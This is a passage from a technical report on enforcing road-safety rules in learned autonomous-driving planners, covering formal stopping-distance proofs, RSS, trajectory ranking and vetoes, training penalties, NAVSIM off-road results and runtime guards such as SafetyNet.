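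The margin also has to grow with distance, because heading errors shift distant edges most. A truck travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 4 m/s² needs 50 metres to stop. At that distance, an error of one degree moves the edge by more than the half metre the truck has to spare, so its software could not verify the stop. At 9 metres per second, the truck stops in about 10 metres and the same error takes up a third of that half metre, so slowing down is one way to recover usable width.

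The vehicle may also deviate from its planned trajectory, so Pek and colleagues compute every position it could reach while following the plan, given its controller, sensor noise and disturbances.

### A rule over time: the red light

The roadway rule applies in the same way at every moment, whereas stopping at a red light involves a sequence of events. Engineers can write such rules in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "until" to ordinary logic. Let "behind" mean that the truck's front bumper has not crossed the stop line. Then the rule is

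**G**((red ∧ behind) → (behind **W** green)).

**G** means "at every moment", ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then". *A* **W** *B* means that *A* stays true until *B* becomes true, or forever if *B* never does. The whole formula means that whenever the light is red and the truck is behind the line, the truck stays behind it until the light turns green. The ordinary "until" operator would also require the light to turn green eventually, so a truck waiting at a signal stuck on red would break the rule.

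A plan covers only a few seconds, and the software usually has no information about when the light will change. It can check the plan as if the light stayed red throughout.

A rule against crossing the stop line on red has the same difficulty as the road edge. A truck travelling at 20 metres per second that is ten metres from the line when the light turns red is still behind the line but cannot stop in time. With a 0.3-second delay and braking of 4 m/s², it needs 56 metres to stop. The yellow phase is meant to prevent this. The truck covers 56 metres in 2.8 seconds, so if the yellow lasts at least that long, a truck that cannot stop when it begins can cross the line before the red. On a wet road that allows braking of only 2 m/s², the stopping distance is 106 metres and the yellow would have to last 5.3 seconds.

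To apply the rule in every planning cycle, a developer can convert it into a speed limit that depends on the distance to the line. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) uses √(2*ad*), where *a* is the braking rate and *d* is the distance to the line less a buffer. At a braking rate of 4 m/s², the limit is 20 m/s when *d* is 50 metres, 10 m/s at 12.5 metres and 4 m/s at 2 metres. The method enforces the limit in proportion to the network's confidence that the light is red. This avoids abrupt stops at lights that turn out to be green, but the limit is no longer a hard constraint at a red light detected with only partial confidence.

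A truck that never leaves its parking space satisfies both the red-light rule and the roadway rule. Computer scientists distinguish safety properties, which require that bad things never happen, from liveness properties, which require that good things eventually do. An example of a liveness property is "if the light is green and the junction is clear, the truck eventually sets off". A recording of a drive can show a breach of a safety property but not of this requirement, since the truck might still set off after the recording ends. Adding a deadline, such as "within five seconds", makes the requirement checkable.

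Temporal logic makes a rule precise, but the formulas become long. Allowing a right turn on red, which is legal in most of the United States, requires another clause. Pek and colleagues object that logical expressions for complex systems are often complex themselves and that engineers must adapt them to new scenarios.

### A safe following distance

Checking the rule "do not hit the vehicle in front" requires accounting for other drivers. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed a set of such rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), at Mobileye, a developer of driver-assistance systems. RSS aims to keep the vehicle from ever causing an accident, which is a weaker goal than never being in one.

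The safe distance comes from a worst case. The front car brakes as hard as the model allows. The rear car accelerates throughout its response time ρ and only then brakes, at a lower rate. With rear speed *v*ᵣ and front speed *v*f, the rear car needs a gap of

*v*ᵣρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*ᵣ + ρ*a*)²/(2*b*) − *v*f²/(2*B*),

or zero if this is negative. Here *a* is the rear car's greatest acceleration during the response time, *b* is the least braking it must then apply, and *B* is the hardest braking it expects from the front car.

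Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2, *b* = 4 and *B* = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 metres while responding and 55.1 metres while braking, and the front car covers 25 metres before it stops. The safe distance is therefore 40.4 metres, or about two seconds of travel at the initial speed.

Another car can always cut in, so the rule does not require the rear car to keep this distance at all times. When the gap becomes too small, the rear car must make a proper response, which means accelerating by no more than *a* during the response time and then braking by at least *b* until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that, on a single-lane road, a rear car that always responds this way never hits the car in front. The proof moves from one safe moment to the next, much as the fail-safe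 scheme moves from one verified plan to the next. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies versions of this rule for cars driving in the same direction and for cars approaching each other.

### What the guarantees assume

The proof holds only if the numbers in the formula are right. The table shows the distance the rear car would need if one of them were wrong, and how far short 40.4 metres would be in the worst case.

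| What is actually true | Distance needed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| All the assumptions hold | 40.4 m | none |
| The front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 45.4 m | 5.0 m |
| The rear car's tyres allow only 3 m/s² instead of 4 | 58.8 m | 18.4 m |
| The front car is travelling at 18 m/s, but the software measured 20 | 45.1 m | 4.8 m |
| The rear car takes 1 second to respond instead of 0.5 | 56.5 m | 16.1 m |

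Cautious values reduce the risk but make it harder for the vehicle to drive in traffic. If the front car might stop instantly, the rear car must stay 65.4 metres behind, and other drivers will keep moving into the gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the values, and allow for different values on wet or icy roads.

The roadway rule depends on friction and perception, but not on how hard another driver brakes. If snow reduces the available steering correction from 2 to 0.5 m/s², the 2° car needs 1.02 metres instead of 0.45 and leaves the road. It also leaves the road on dry asphalt if the real edge is 0.4 metres closer than the software estimates. Steering and braking share the same grip, and braking at 4 m/s² while correcting sideways at 2 m/s² takes about 4.5 m/s² in total. Separate proofs of the car-following and roadway rules therefore do not show that a car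 can obey both on a road that offers only 4 m/s². *Correctness Guarantees for the Composition of Lane Keeping and Adaptive Cruise Control* (2016) addresses the problem of running both functions at once.

Assumptions about other people are harder to check than assumptions about tyres. A car that can accelerate or brake at 8 m/s² could be up to 64 metres ahead of or behind its expected position after four seconds. If the software treated all that space as occupied, it would find few acceptable plans. Pek, Koschi and Althoff therefore keep their verified plans short and start by assuming that drivers obey certain rules, such as not reversing in a lane. If someone breaks a rule, their software stops assuming that person will follow it. In their tests, they also assume that pedestrians accelerate at no more than 0.6 m/s². At that rate, a person takes five seconds to go from standing still to jogging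 at 3 m/s, and a child running after a ball would accelerate much faster.

Dropping an assumption may also come too late to keep the vehicle safe if a plan is already under way. *Enhancing motion safety by identifying safety-critical passageways* therefore divides a plan into sections where the vehicle can stay safe indefinitely and sections where it cannot if someone breaks the assumptions. While overtaking, for instance, the car may pass a point after which it can no longer safely drop back. The method shortens the risky sections before the vehicle starts the plan, but it does not always eliminate them.

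Bagnell's example of a wrong-way driver shows how much this matters in rare scenarios. The RSS formula for two cars approaching each other assumes that both will brake. At 20 metres per second each, with the response time and acceleration used above and both cars braking at 4 m/s², they need about 131 metres between them. If the wrong-way driver never brakes, stopping in the lane does not prevent the collision at any distance. Under RSS, the wrong-way driver would be responsible, but the truck may still need to swerve.

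People disagree about how much such proofs are worth. The online essay *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* originally claimed that, if other road users follow the rules, cars that obey RSS will have accidents only when their sensors are wrong. A critic replied that the road might be more slippery than the software estimates, or that the software might misread the road layout even with accurate sensor data. The essay's author changed "have" to "cause", added several exceptions and put "modulo assumptions" in the title. That phrase came from Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, who argued in the same discussion that nobody can prove safety in an open world because the system would need a perfect measure of its own ignorance. He proposed stating the assumptions openly and measuring progress by how far developers can reduce them.

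Another commenter doubted that such rules could work as a check on a learned driver, arguing that either they would restrict the car too much for it to drive well or nobody could prove that the permitted actions were safe. The truck that no longer fits between the barriers supports the first half of that objection. But Matthias Althoff said in a statement from the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2020) that his group's safety module did not reduce driving performance in simulation. That is the developers' own assessment, and it depends on the assumption that other people obey the traffic rules.

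Dietterich's proposal suits the roadway rule better than it suits most rules. A developer can measure steering delay, tyre grip and the error in the estimated position of the road edge, and can widen the margin or slow the truck when any of them gets worse. This doesn't help when the network classifies floodwater as road, because the software gets no sign that its estimate is wrong and so doesn't slow the truck.

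## Enforcing rules inside the planner: proposals, ranking and training

A condition such as "no part of the footprint leaves the drivable area" affects the drive only if some part of the system applies it. Inside the planner, a developer can apply it when the system generates candidate trajectories, when it ranks them, or in advance, by training the network to avoid violations. (A separate check can also run after the planner has chosen, as in Waymo's validation layer.)

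### Proposing only what the vehicle can drive

A planner cannot choose a trajectory it never generates, so a rule can be enforced by generating only trajectories that satisfy it. Bagnell calls this "correctness by construction", and Aurora uses it for simple requirements. Its system proposes only trajectories a truck could follow with its steering, throttle and brakes. Bagnell compares this to considering only grammatical answers to a question.

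A planner can produce such trajectories by generating controls first and calculating the path from them. The planner in *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (Abouelazm, Polley and colleagues, 2026) picks a final speed and a change of heading, and converts them into a steady acceleration and turning rate. For a car travelling at 10 metres per second, slowing to 4 and turning 30° over three seconds means braking at 2 m/s² and turning 10° per second. The planner adds small, smooth random variations to these controls and calculates where each version would take the car.

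Another way is to reuse trajectories that people have driven. *Hydra-MDP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) groups 700,000 trajectories from nuPlan into as many as 8,192 typical ones, each four seconds long. Its planner always picks from this fixed list.

Neither method ensures that the vehicle stays on the road, since a path that is easy to drive on an open field may cross a kerb. Bagnell considers complex requirements hard to enforce during generation, and compares the problem to the trouble image generators have giving people the right number of fingers. Aurora therefore leaves such requirements to the ranking stage.

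### Planning relative to the lane

The choice of coordinates can make generated trajectories much more likely to stay on the road. Most learned models express a path in metres ahead and metres to the side. Frenet coordinates instead give the distance *s* along the centre of a lane and the distance *d* to one side of it. A car that continues straight into a bend with a 50-metre radius is 3.9 metres from the centreline after 20 metres, while a car that keeps *d* = 0 follows the bend.

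*Stay on Track* (Hallgarten, Kisa and colleagues, 2023) presents a wrapper that adds these coordinates to existing models that forecast other vehicles' paths. The wrapper finds every lane centreline the vehicle might follow, converts the scene into coordinates along each one and runs the model on each version. It then converts the forecasts back and combines them. The model keeps its architecture but must be trained on data in the new coordinates.

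They tested the wrapper on the reshaped roads that Bahari and colleagues devised. The table shows the total probability each model assigned to forecasts with at least one point off the road.

| Model | Original roads | Single turn | Double turn | Ripples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneGCN | 0.7% | 38.2% | 63.9% | 61.2% |
| LaneGCN with wrapper | 1.1% | 3.1% | 3.5% | 2.9% |
| MultiPath++ | 1.7% | 65.5% | 67.1% | 72.9% |
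| MultiPath++ with wrapper | 1.2% | 3.6% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Constant acceleration | 14.5% | 58.2% | 57.6% | 61.9% |
| Constant acceleration with wrapper | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0.0% |

The wrapper improves the constant-acceleration model even more, although that model isn't trained on data, so most of the improvement must come from the coordinates. Removing the vehicle's past motion from LaneGCN's input, which should also stop it from extrapolating, left the off-road probability at 55% to 69%. On ordinary roads, the wrapper increased the average error of LaneGCN's best forecast from 0.65 to 0.74 metres.

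Most of the remaining failures occurred where lanes branch. If a vehicle had just passed the start of a branch, the wrapper assigned it to one lane and missed the other. The models could partly compensate by forecasting a path towards the missed lane, but some points on that path were slightly off the road.

The wrapper encourages lane-following without requiring it, because a model can still output any value of *d*. A developer planning the vehicle's own path could add a hard limit on *d*, but the centreline comes from a map. If the map is out of date, the planner may be unable to propose a path along a new lane, and the ranking stage can only choose from the proposed paths.

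### Aurora's proposer-ranker

Aurora calls its planner a proposer-ranker, because it proposes a broad set of candidate trajectories, ranks them by score and follows the best.

Most of the score is a reward *R* learned from expert drivers. Bagnell's account links rewards to probabilities with the formula that Scobee and Sastry used to infer constraints:

*P*(τ) = exp(*R*(τ)) / (sum of exp(*R*) over all candidates).

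Training here fits the reward to make the experts' recorded choices as probable as possible, whereas Scobee and Sastry took the reward as given.

For a scene in which the expert drove τ\*, training tries to increase

ln *P*(τ\*) = *R*(τ\*) − ln(sum of exp(*R*) over all candidates).

The slope of this expression is 1 − *P*(τ\*) with respect to *R*(τ\*), and −*P*(τ) with respect to the reward of any other candidate τ. Training therefore raises the reward of the expert's trajectory and lowers the others, especially those of candidates that the model wrongly considers likely. If the model gives a candidate a probability of one in a thousand, that candidate's reward barely changes. This training is enough to imitate experts in familiar traffic, but it leaves the rewards of rare, bad manoeuvres poorly determined, which is a good reason to add a rule.

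### Vetoing the most human-like candidate

Bagnell says that ranking makes guardrails and invariants simpler to encode, but he doesn't give a formula. The most direct method is to veto any candidate that breaks a rule by setting its reward to minus infinity. The candidate's probability is then exactly zero, whatever its learned reward was.

Suppose a truck is on a country road with no shoulder, and a wide farm vehicle has stopped in the oncoming lane, partly over the centre line. Most drivers would put two wheels on the grass and keep going.

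| Candidate | Learned reward | Probability without the veto | Probability with the veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going with the right wheels 0.4 m onto the grass | 3 | 70.5% | 0% |
| Slow to walking pace and pass on the road with 20 cm to spare | 2 | 26.0% | 88.1% |
| Stop and wait | 0 | 3.5% | 11.9% |

The veto makes the truck pass slowly on the road instead of driving onto the grass. It doesn't change the comparison between the other two candidates, since passing slowly is 7.4 times as probable as waiting in both columns. The design is attractive mainly because a few written rules can remove candidates while the learned reward still decides everything else.

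A veto can exclude the better option when its rule leaves something out. If someone is standing beside the farm vehicle, 20 centimetres is far too little room and the grass may be the better choice, but a ranking with only the roadway rule would still exclude it. More rules can help. Bagnell mentions that Aurora enforces a rule at this stage that the truck must not avoid an expected collision by causing a new one.

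### When every candidate fails

Now suppose the farm vehicle is just beyond a crest. The truck is travelling at 20 metres per second when its sensors first detect the vehicle, 45 metres ahead. The remaining gap is too narrow for the truck to pass on the road without a collision, and driving onto the grass breaks the roadway rule. Braking at 4 m/s² after a 0.3-second delay takes 56 metres, so the candidate that stops would also hit the farm vehicle.

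When all three candidates are vetoed, every term in the sum is zero, so the formula divides zero by zero and the ranker's output is undefined. The developer must specify a fallback in advance.

The proposer causes this failure, because braking at 6 m/s² would stop the truck in 39 metres but none of the candidates brakes that hard. A developer can prevent this by always including a full emergency stop among the proposals. If the farm vehicle were only 30 metres away, even that stop would be too long, and the truck would need a way to choose which rule to break. A planner that always keeps a verified stop available would have avoided that choice by slowing the truck before the crest. Bagnell doesn't describe what Aurora's truck does when every candidate breaks a rule.

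Abouelazm and colleagues show a similar failure in a learned planner called SparseDrive. A traffic light broadcast its red status by radio, but all of SparseDrive's candidate plans entered the junction, so re-ranking them could not produce one that stopped.

### Learning costs over reachable trajectories

Their own planner addresses this by scoring many more candidates. It generates 512 trajectories, grouped by intention, such as slowing down or turning sharply. A network then predicts a cost between 0 and 100 for each trajectory at each moment. In a test on German roads, the final candidates were much more varied than SparseDrive's, with endpoints an average of 11.9 metres apart instead of 3.4.

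The network learns these costs by comparison with the human driver. If *C*\* is the cost of the human's trajectory and *C* that of another candidate, the loss is

max(0, *C*\* − *C* + *m*),

where the margin *m* grows with the distance between the two trajectories and increases sharply if the candidate hits something or leaves the road. Suppose the human's trajectory costs 10, and a candidate close to it costs 30 but clips the kerb. With a margin of 5 for distance alone, the loss is zero and the network learns nothing from the comparison. If leaving the road raises the margin to 50, the loss is 30 and training increases the candidate's cost. This corrects the weakness of ordinary imitation loss, which treats equal distances from the human's path as equally bad.

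The planner can also accept rules after training. An outside source, such as the traffic light's radio signal, supplies a penalty *E* between 0 and 1 for each moment of each trajectory, and the planner replaces the learned cost *C* with

(1 − *E*)*C* + 100*E*.

When *E* = 1, the cost at that moment rises to the maximum. Abouelazm and colleagues call this "cost repair", and in their example it produces trajectories that obey the red light.

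The repair is a soft constraint because the planner averages costs over time. Suppose a trajectory has six time steps that each cost 10, and it cuts across a forbidden corner in one of them. The repair raises that step's cost to 100 and the average to 25, so the planner would still prefer this trajectory to a lawful one that costs 30 at every step. The planner also blends the controls of the trajectories within each group, giving more weight to lower-cost ones, and does not check the blended path against the rule.

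On nuScenes, the planner's trajectories collided in 0.07% of cases, compared with 0.20% when the margin reflected only distance from the human. On the German recordings, which it was not trained on, the rate was 0.68%, compared with 2.73% for SparseDrive. The learned costs transferred less well. They were higher for an unsafe candidate than for a safe one in 86% of comparisons on nuScenes but only 63% on the German recordings, where guessing would give 50%. The collision rates don't measure how often the planner left the road.

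### NAVSIM and its drivable-area score

*NAVSIM* (2024), the benchmark behind several results earlier in this report, does measure this, using nuPlan recordings. A planner receives camera and lidar data from one moment, plus the car's speed, acceleration and route instruction, and outputs a fixed trajectory for the next four seconds. A simulated controller follows that trajectory while the other road users repeat their recorded movements.

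The score for each scene is

*N* × *D* × (5*P* + 5*T* + 2*C*)/12,

where *N* falls to 0 for most at-fault collisions, *P* is progress along the route, *T* is 1 if the car keeps enough time in hand to avoid a collision, and *C* is comfort. The drivable-area score *D* is 1 if the car stays inside the mapped area throughout and 0 if it does not. As *FPD-Drive* (2026) notes, the test covers the vehicle's whole footprint. Because *D* multiplies everything else, a single corner over the edge reduces the score for that scene to zero.

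Averaged over all scenes, *D* is the percentage of trajectories that stayed inside the drivable area. The standard test has 12,146 scenes, so a score of 99 means about 120 trajectories left it.

The scenes are harder than ordinary driving because the researchers removed those that a car could handle by holding its speed and direction. They also removed any scene in which the human driver's trajectory scored below 0.8. Leaving the drivable area gives a score of zero, so the human score of 100 for *D* results from this filter. The filter also removes scenes where a driver had good reason to leave the mapped area, such as making way for an ambulance. A later version of the benchmark adds driving direction and traffic lights, and ignores a rule in any scene where the human driver broke it.

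In NAVSIM, the planner never produces a second trajectory in response to the effects of its first. *S2Planner* (2026) therefore cautions that the score does not measure long drives in which other road users react.

### Learning to predict a rule's result

Hydra-MDP trains a network to predict whether a trajectory would pass NAVSIM's tests. Li and colleagues first simulated every trajectory on their fixed list in every training scene, using the recorded positions of the road and the other vehicles. This gave them a result for each rule, such as "leaves the drivable area". The network then learned to predict those results from camera and lidar data alone. While driving, it combines its predictions into a cost:

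−*w*₁ ln *S*(human-like) − *w*₂ ln *S*(no collision) − *w*₃ ln *S*(on the road) − *w*₄ ln *S*(other goals),

where each *S* is a predicted score. The planner follows the trajectory with the lowest total.

The weights can change which candidate the planner picks. Suppose two candidates are equal except that one scores 0.2 for being human-like and 0.6 for staying on the road, while the other scores 0.01 and 0.99. If *w*₁ and *w*₃ are both 0.5, the costs are 1.06 and 2.31, and the planner picks the human-like candidate despite its 40% chance of leaving the road. If *w*₁ is 0.05 instead, the costs are 0.34 and 0.24, and it picks the safer one. Li and colleagues searched for the best weights and found that *w*₁ should be between 0.01 and 0.1, and *w*₂ and *w*₃ between 0.1 and 1.

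A version trained only by imitation left the drivable area in 10.9% of scenes. Adding the predicted rule results reduced this to 8.3%, and tuning the weights reduced it to 3.9%. A combination of three models with larger image networks reached 1.8%. By contrast, the rate fell only from 11.2% to 10.9% when an imitation-trained planner's candidates were checked against positions from its own perception system.

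As *S*(on the road) approaches zero, the cost grows without limit, so the formula is almost a veto on candidates that the network predicts with near certainty will leave the road. However, the cost depends on the network's own predictions, so errors in them also affect the cost.

### Penalties and the slope problem

A planner that outputs positions directly, without choosing from a list, can learn from an extra term in its training loss:

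*L* = *L*(imitation) + λ · *L*(off-road).

Training calculates the slope of the loss, which is how much the loss would change if each planned point moved slightly, and adjusts the network to move the points in the direction that lowers the loss. The off-road term's effect on training therefore depends on how the term changes when the points move slightly.

The obvious off-road loss term uses a mask that is 0 on the road and 1 off it, which doesn't indicate which way to move an off-road point during training. A point 60 centimetres past the edge has a loss of 1, and the loss is still 1 if the point moves 10 centimetres back towards the road. The slope is zero everywhere except at the edge, where the loss jumps. *Diverse and Admissible Trajectory Forecasting through Multimodal Context Understanding* (2020) describes this problem and replaces the mask with a map of distances to the road.

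If the off-road term uses distance, it can be max(0, *m* − *S*), where *S* is the distance to the edge in metres, positive on the road and negative off it, and *m* is a safety margin. If *m* is 20 centimetres, the point 60 centimetres past the edge has a loss of 0.8. Moving it back by 10 centimetres reduces the loss to 0.7, so the loss now slopes steadily down towards the road. *A Multi-Loss Strategy for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (2024) uses a penalty of this kind, whose slope points to the nearest drivable spot.

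Recent planners use the idea in different ways. *Integration Matters* (2026) measures how far outside the road the vehicle's farthest-out corner lies, which accounts for the vehicle's width. *FeaXDrive* (2026) uses the distance while it generates a trajectory, so it still corrects trajectories after training. In *ReflectDrive-2* (2026), the network outputs a probability for each possible position, and the penalty lowers the probability of positions outside the road.

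A yes/no label is enough to train a network that chooses from a fixed list of trajectories, because training adjusts each trajectory's probability instead of moving its points. *Motion Prediction using Trajectory Sets and Self-Driving Domain Knowledge* (2020) used such labels to make off-road forecasts less likely, and Hydra-MDP uses its rule results as labels in the same way.

### DriveSafer

In *DriveSafer*, Sural and Rajkumar (2026) combined training penalties with a choice between trajectories during driving. They used DiffusionDrive, a planner that adds random noise to a few typical trajectories and refines them in two steps. They trained it with added penalties for leaving the drivable area, coming too close to other road users and moving jerkily.

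During driving, DriveSafer takes DiffusionDrive's top-ranked trajectory and creates variations with small changes in heading, speed and sideways position. It adds the second- and third-ranked trajectories, scores them all using the map and the predicted positions of other road users, and follows the safest.

| NAVSIM result, out of 12,146 scenes | DiffusionDrive | DriveSafer |
|---|---|---|
| Left the drivable area | 448 | 154 |
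| Total score of zero, for any reason | 653 | 340 |
| Total score of zero without leaving the drivable area | 205 | 186 |

Off-road failures fell by about two thirds, from 3.7% of scenes to 1.3%. The remaining failures, mainly collisions, hardly changed (last row, derived from the other two), so almost all of the improvement came from staying on the road.

Sural and Rajkumar do not report how much of this gain came from the training penalties and how much from the selection step, but the selection step seems more likely to have caused most of it. Their off-road penalty uses a yes/no mask, so it probably gave the network little guidance. It also treats the car as a single point, so a car with one side over the road's edge may get no penalty in training, although NAVSIM would score it zero.

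That step has an advantage that DiffusionDrive lacked, because it uses the underlying map, and NAVSIM also judges the drivable area from a map. Sural and Rajkumar assume that the car knows its position accurately enough to use the map, an assumption they consider reasonable for many modern vehicles. On a real road, any error in the map or in the car's estimated position would carry over into the step's output.

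Even with the map, 154 trajectories left the drivable area. In some scenes, every variation may have left it, since small changes to a bad trajectory often produce another bad one. In others, a trajectory that left the road may have scored highest because it was safer in other ways, which a veto would not allow.

### SafeDrive

*SafeDrive* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2026) got a slightly lower off-road rate by ranking candidate trajectories against the network's own prediction of the road. Its planner starts with 256 typical trajectories, keeps the 128 that look safest, and predicts how other road users would move in response to each.

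To test whether a candidate stays on the road, the planner looks up the predicted drivable-area probability at nine points on the car: the centre, the corners and the middle of each side. It does this for eight moments over four seconds, then multiplies all 72 probabilities and a separate learned score for each moment. If every point has a probability of 0.999, the product of the 72 is 0.93. If one corner drops to 0.05 at one moment, the product cannot be higher than 0.05. Multiplying therefore prevents a brief departure from being averaged out, which could happen in the planner from Abouelazm and colleagues.

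SafeDrive stayed in the drivable area in 99.0% of NAVSIM's scenes and had 61 collisions. Without the checks at each moment, it stayed in the drivable area in 98.2% of scenes.

Better perception of the road edge helps little unless the planner compares trajectories with it when ranking them. In another comparison, Kim, Oh and colleagues gave DiffusionDrive's planner a better perception network, and its drivable-area score rose only from 96.2 to 96.3. With the same change, SafeDrive's score rose from 97.3 to 99.0.

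The final choice still combines the road check with other goals in a weighted sum, so the constraint is soft. The researchers say their safety scores are proxies and do not formally guarantee safety.

### Why a penalty does not reach zero

A training penalty makes violations less common, but several things keep the rate above zero, even with a well-designed distance term.

Training minimises an average, and a penalty has to compete with everything else in it. Suppose snow hides the road edge, so that two kinds of scene look the same to the network. In 95 scenes out of 100, the road widens and the human driver moves one metre to the right. In the other five, it doesn't widen, and moving right means leaving the road. The network must either move right every time or stay put every time. If each wrong choice costs 1 in imitation loss and each road departure costs λ, the average losses are

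- moving right: 0.05 + 0.05λ;
- staying put: 0.95.

Moving right has the lower loss unless λ is more than 18. If the road failed to widen in only one scene in 10,000, λ would have to be almost 10,000. The rarer the danger, the larger the penalty has to be, and a very large penalty makes the vehicle hesitate on ordinary roads whenever it is slightly unsure of the edge.

Rewards computed by rules, such as the one World Engine used for reinforcement learning, have the same limitation. Such a reward can fall to zero when the car leaves the road, as NAVSIM's score does, but training still averages it over many scenes. If a change to the policy gains two points in each of 99 scenes and loses 90 points in the hundredth because the car leaves the road, the average rises by about one point, so training favours the change.

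A penalty also applies only to the scenes used in training. Even if training eliminated every violation in those scenes, the planner could still violate rules on a new road, where only a ranking step or a later check could stop a bad trajectory.

### The remaining violation rates

The table compares the systems on the same 12,146 scenes. The counts marked "about" are calculated from rounded percentages. TransFuser is an older system that learns mainly by imitation.

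| System | How the roadway rule enters | Scenes with a road departure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser | no explicit rule in planning | about 870 | 7.2% |
| DiffusionDrive | no explicit rule in planning | 448 | 3.7% |
| Hydra-MDP, three models combined | learned rule predictions in the ranking | about 220 | 1.8% |
| DriveSafer | training penalty, and selection with a map | 154 | 1.3% |
| SafeDrive | learned predictions and a predicted road map in the ranking | about 120 | 1.0% |

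The systems also differ in their image networks and training, so the table does not isolate the effect of the rules. The difference between DriveSafer and SafeDrive is small, and SafeDrive used no stored map while driving.

A 1% rate on NAVSIM could overstate or understate how often a car would leave the road in real driving. NAVSIM selects difficult scenes and makes the car follow one trajectory for four seconds. A vehicle that plans ten times a second would replace that trajectory about 40 times, and the next plan would prevent some of the departures. But each scene starts from a position that a human driver had reached, so the benchmark leaves out situations caused by the policy's own earlier errors.

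Results are much worse on a harder set of scenes, the difficult part of NAVSIM's second version. *SimWAM* (2026) reports that DriveLaW, another 2026 system, had a drivable-area score of 89.1 in the recorded scenes and 67.6 in synthesised versions of them, where other vehicles react to the car.

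## Checking the planner's output while the car drives

Even SafeDrive left the drivable area in about 1% of NAVSIM scenes. Many developers therefore add a runtime guard, a separate check on the planner's output before the steering and brakes act on it. The guard takes in the proposed trajectory or command, the vehicle's speed and a description of the scene. It runs in every planning cycle but intervenes only when the proposal breaks a rule.

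Suppose a truck's planner proposes to continue at the same speed toward a pallet in its lane. A guard could reject that trajectory and choose another, such as one that passes the pallet on the left. It could keep the planner's steering and lower the speed just enough to stop in time. Or it could hand control to a fallback that pulls onto the shoulder and stops.

The checks a guard can make depend on what the planner outputs. A trajectory gives the truck's planned positions over the next three seconds, so a guard can test each one against the road edge. A steering and throttle command covers only the next instant, so the guard has to convert a future danger into a limit on what the truck may do now.

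### Rejecting a trajectory and choosing another

*SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang et al., 2021) describes an early guard, built at Toyota's Woven Planet, that rejects whole trajectories. A network trained on 300 hours of human driving proposed each trajectory. Hand-written code then checked that the car could physically follow it, that it kept clear of the predicted positions of other road users, and that it obeyed traffic rules on stop signs, red lights, right of way and staying on the drivable surface.

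If a trajectory failed any check, the code generated alternatives that followed the lane and either held a steady speed, kept a distance from the vehicle ahead or made an emergency stop. It discarded the alternatives that failed the same checks and used the remaining one closest to the network's proposal. The table shows the simulation results.

| Events per 1,000 miles | Network alone | With the guard |
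|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Overly passive driving | 213.9 | 277.0 |

A "collision" here includes coming within five centimetres of a road boundary, so the 95% reduction probably includes some avoided road departures. One of the main reasons the guard intervened was that the planned trajectory left the drivable surface, usually because the network had cut a corner.

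The collision rate is still one every 217 miles. Vitelli and colleagues attribute most of the remaining failures to two gaps in the guard. It set no limit on how close the car could drive to a lane boundary, and it did not fully allow for errors in predicting other drivers. In one simulated failure, the car was close to the dividing line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, and the fallback trajectory could not keep a comfortable distance from it. The guard had accepted the trajectory that brought the car there because that trajectory broke no rule, even though it left the car without a good response.

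The team also drove more than 150 miles in San Francisco with safety drivers on board. The guard was in control about 7.9% of the time, so it has to drive well itself. In simulation, it kept collisions low even with networks trained on less than 50 hours of driving. But a worse network presumably leaves more of the driving to the guard, whose simple lane-following trajectories don't cover every maneuver the network was meant to learn.

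### Making the smallest correction

A guard can also keep most of the planner's command and change only what breaks a rule. Write *x*₀ for the proposed command and *S* for the set of commands that satisfy every active limit. The guard executes the command *x* in *S* that minimises

½‖*x* − *x*₀‖²,

which is half the squared distance between *x* and the proposal. Mathematicians call this the projection of *x*₀ onto *S*. If the proposal already satisfies every limit, the closest permitted command is the proposal itself, and the guard changes nothing.

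Patiño Idarraga and colleagues use a projection on commands made up of two numbers. The first, *u*, runs from −1 for full braking to 1 for full throttle, and the second, *s*, is the steering. Suppose the network proposes *u* = 0.3 and *s* = 0.2 as the car approaches a red light. The red-light rule limits *u* to at most −0.4, a speed rule limits it to at most 0.1, and the steering may not exceed 0.5 in either direction. The closest permitted command is *u* = −0.4 and *s* = 0.2, so the car brakes and keeps the proposed steering.

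Each of their rules limits only one of the two numbers, so the projection cuts each number back to its strictest limit. A rule that links them would be more complicated. Steering and braking share the tyres' grip, for example, which an engineer might express as *u*² + *s*² ≤ 1. If the network proposes *u* = −0.8 and *s* = 0.8, the closest permitted command is about −0.71 and 0.71, so the car brakes less hard and steers less sharply. If a child is directly ahead, full braking might be much safer, but the projection only minimises the change to the command.

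### Five rules for a frozen network

The guard that Patiño Idarraga and colleagues published in August 2026 is "neuro-symbolic", meaning that it combines a neural network with written rules. They attached it to TransFuser v6, a driving network that uses cameras, lidar and radar, and left the network frozen, so its training did not change. The guard reads the network's detected objects, its map of the scene from above, its planned path and the radar returns. It applies five rules:

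| Rule | What it limits |
|---|---|
| Do not drive into an obstacle on the planned path | throttle and braking |
| Keep to the urban speed limit | throttle and braking |
| Stop at red lights | throttle and braking |
| Give way to pedestrians who are crossing or about to cross | throttle and braking |
| Do not steer too sharply for the current speed | steering |

The red-light rule shows how a distance becomes a limit on the command. The guard compares the current speed *v* with *v*ₛ, the √(2*ad*) speed limit for stopping in time. The limit on *u* is

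(*v*ₛ − *v*)/*v*꜀,

kept between −1 and 1, where *v*꜀ is a constant that converts a speed difference into a command. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 metres per second, with 8 metres available and braking of 4 m/s². Then *v*ₛ is 8 metres per second, and with *v*꜀ = 5 the limit is −0.4, as in the example above.

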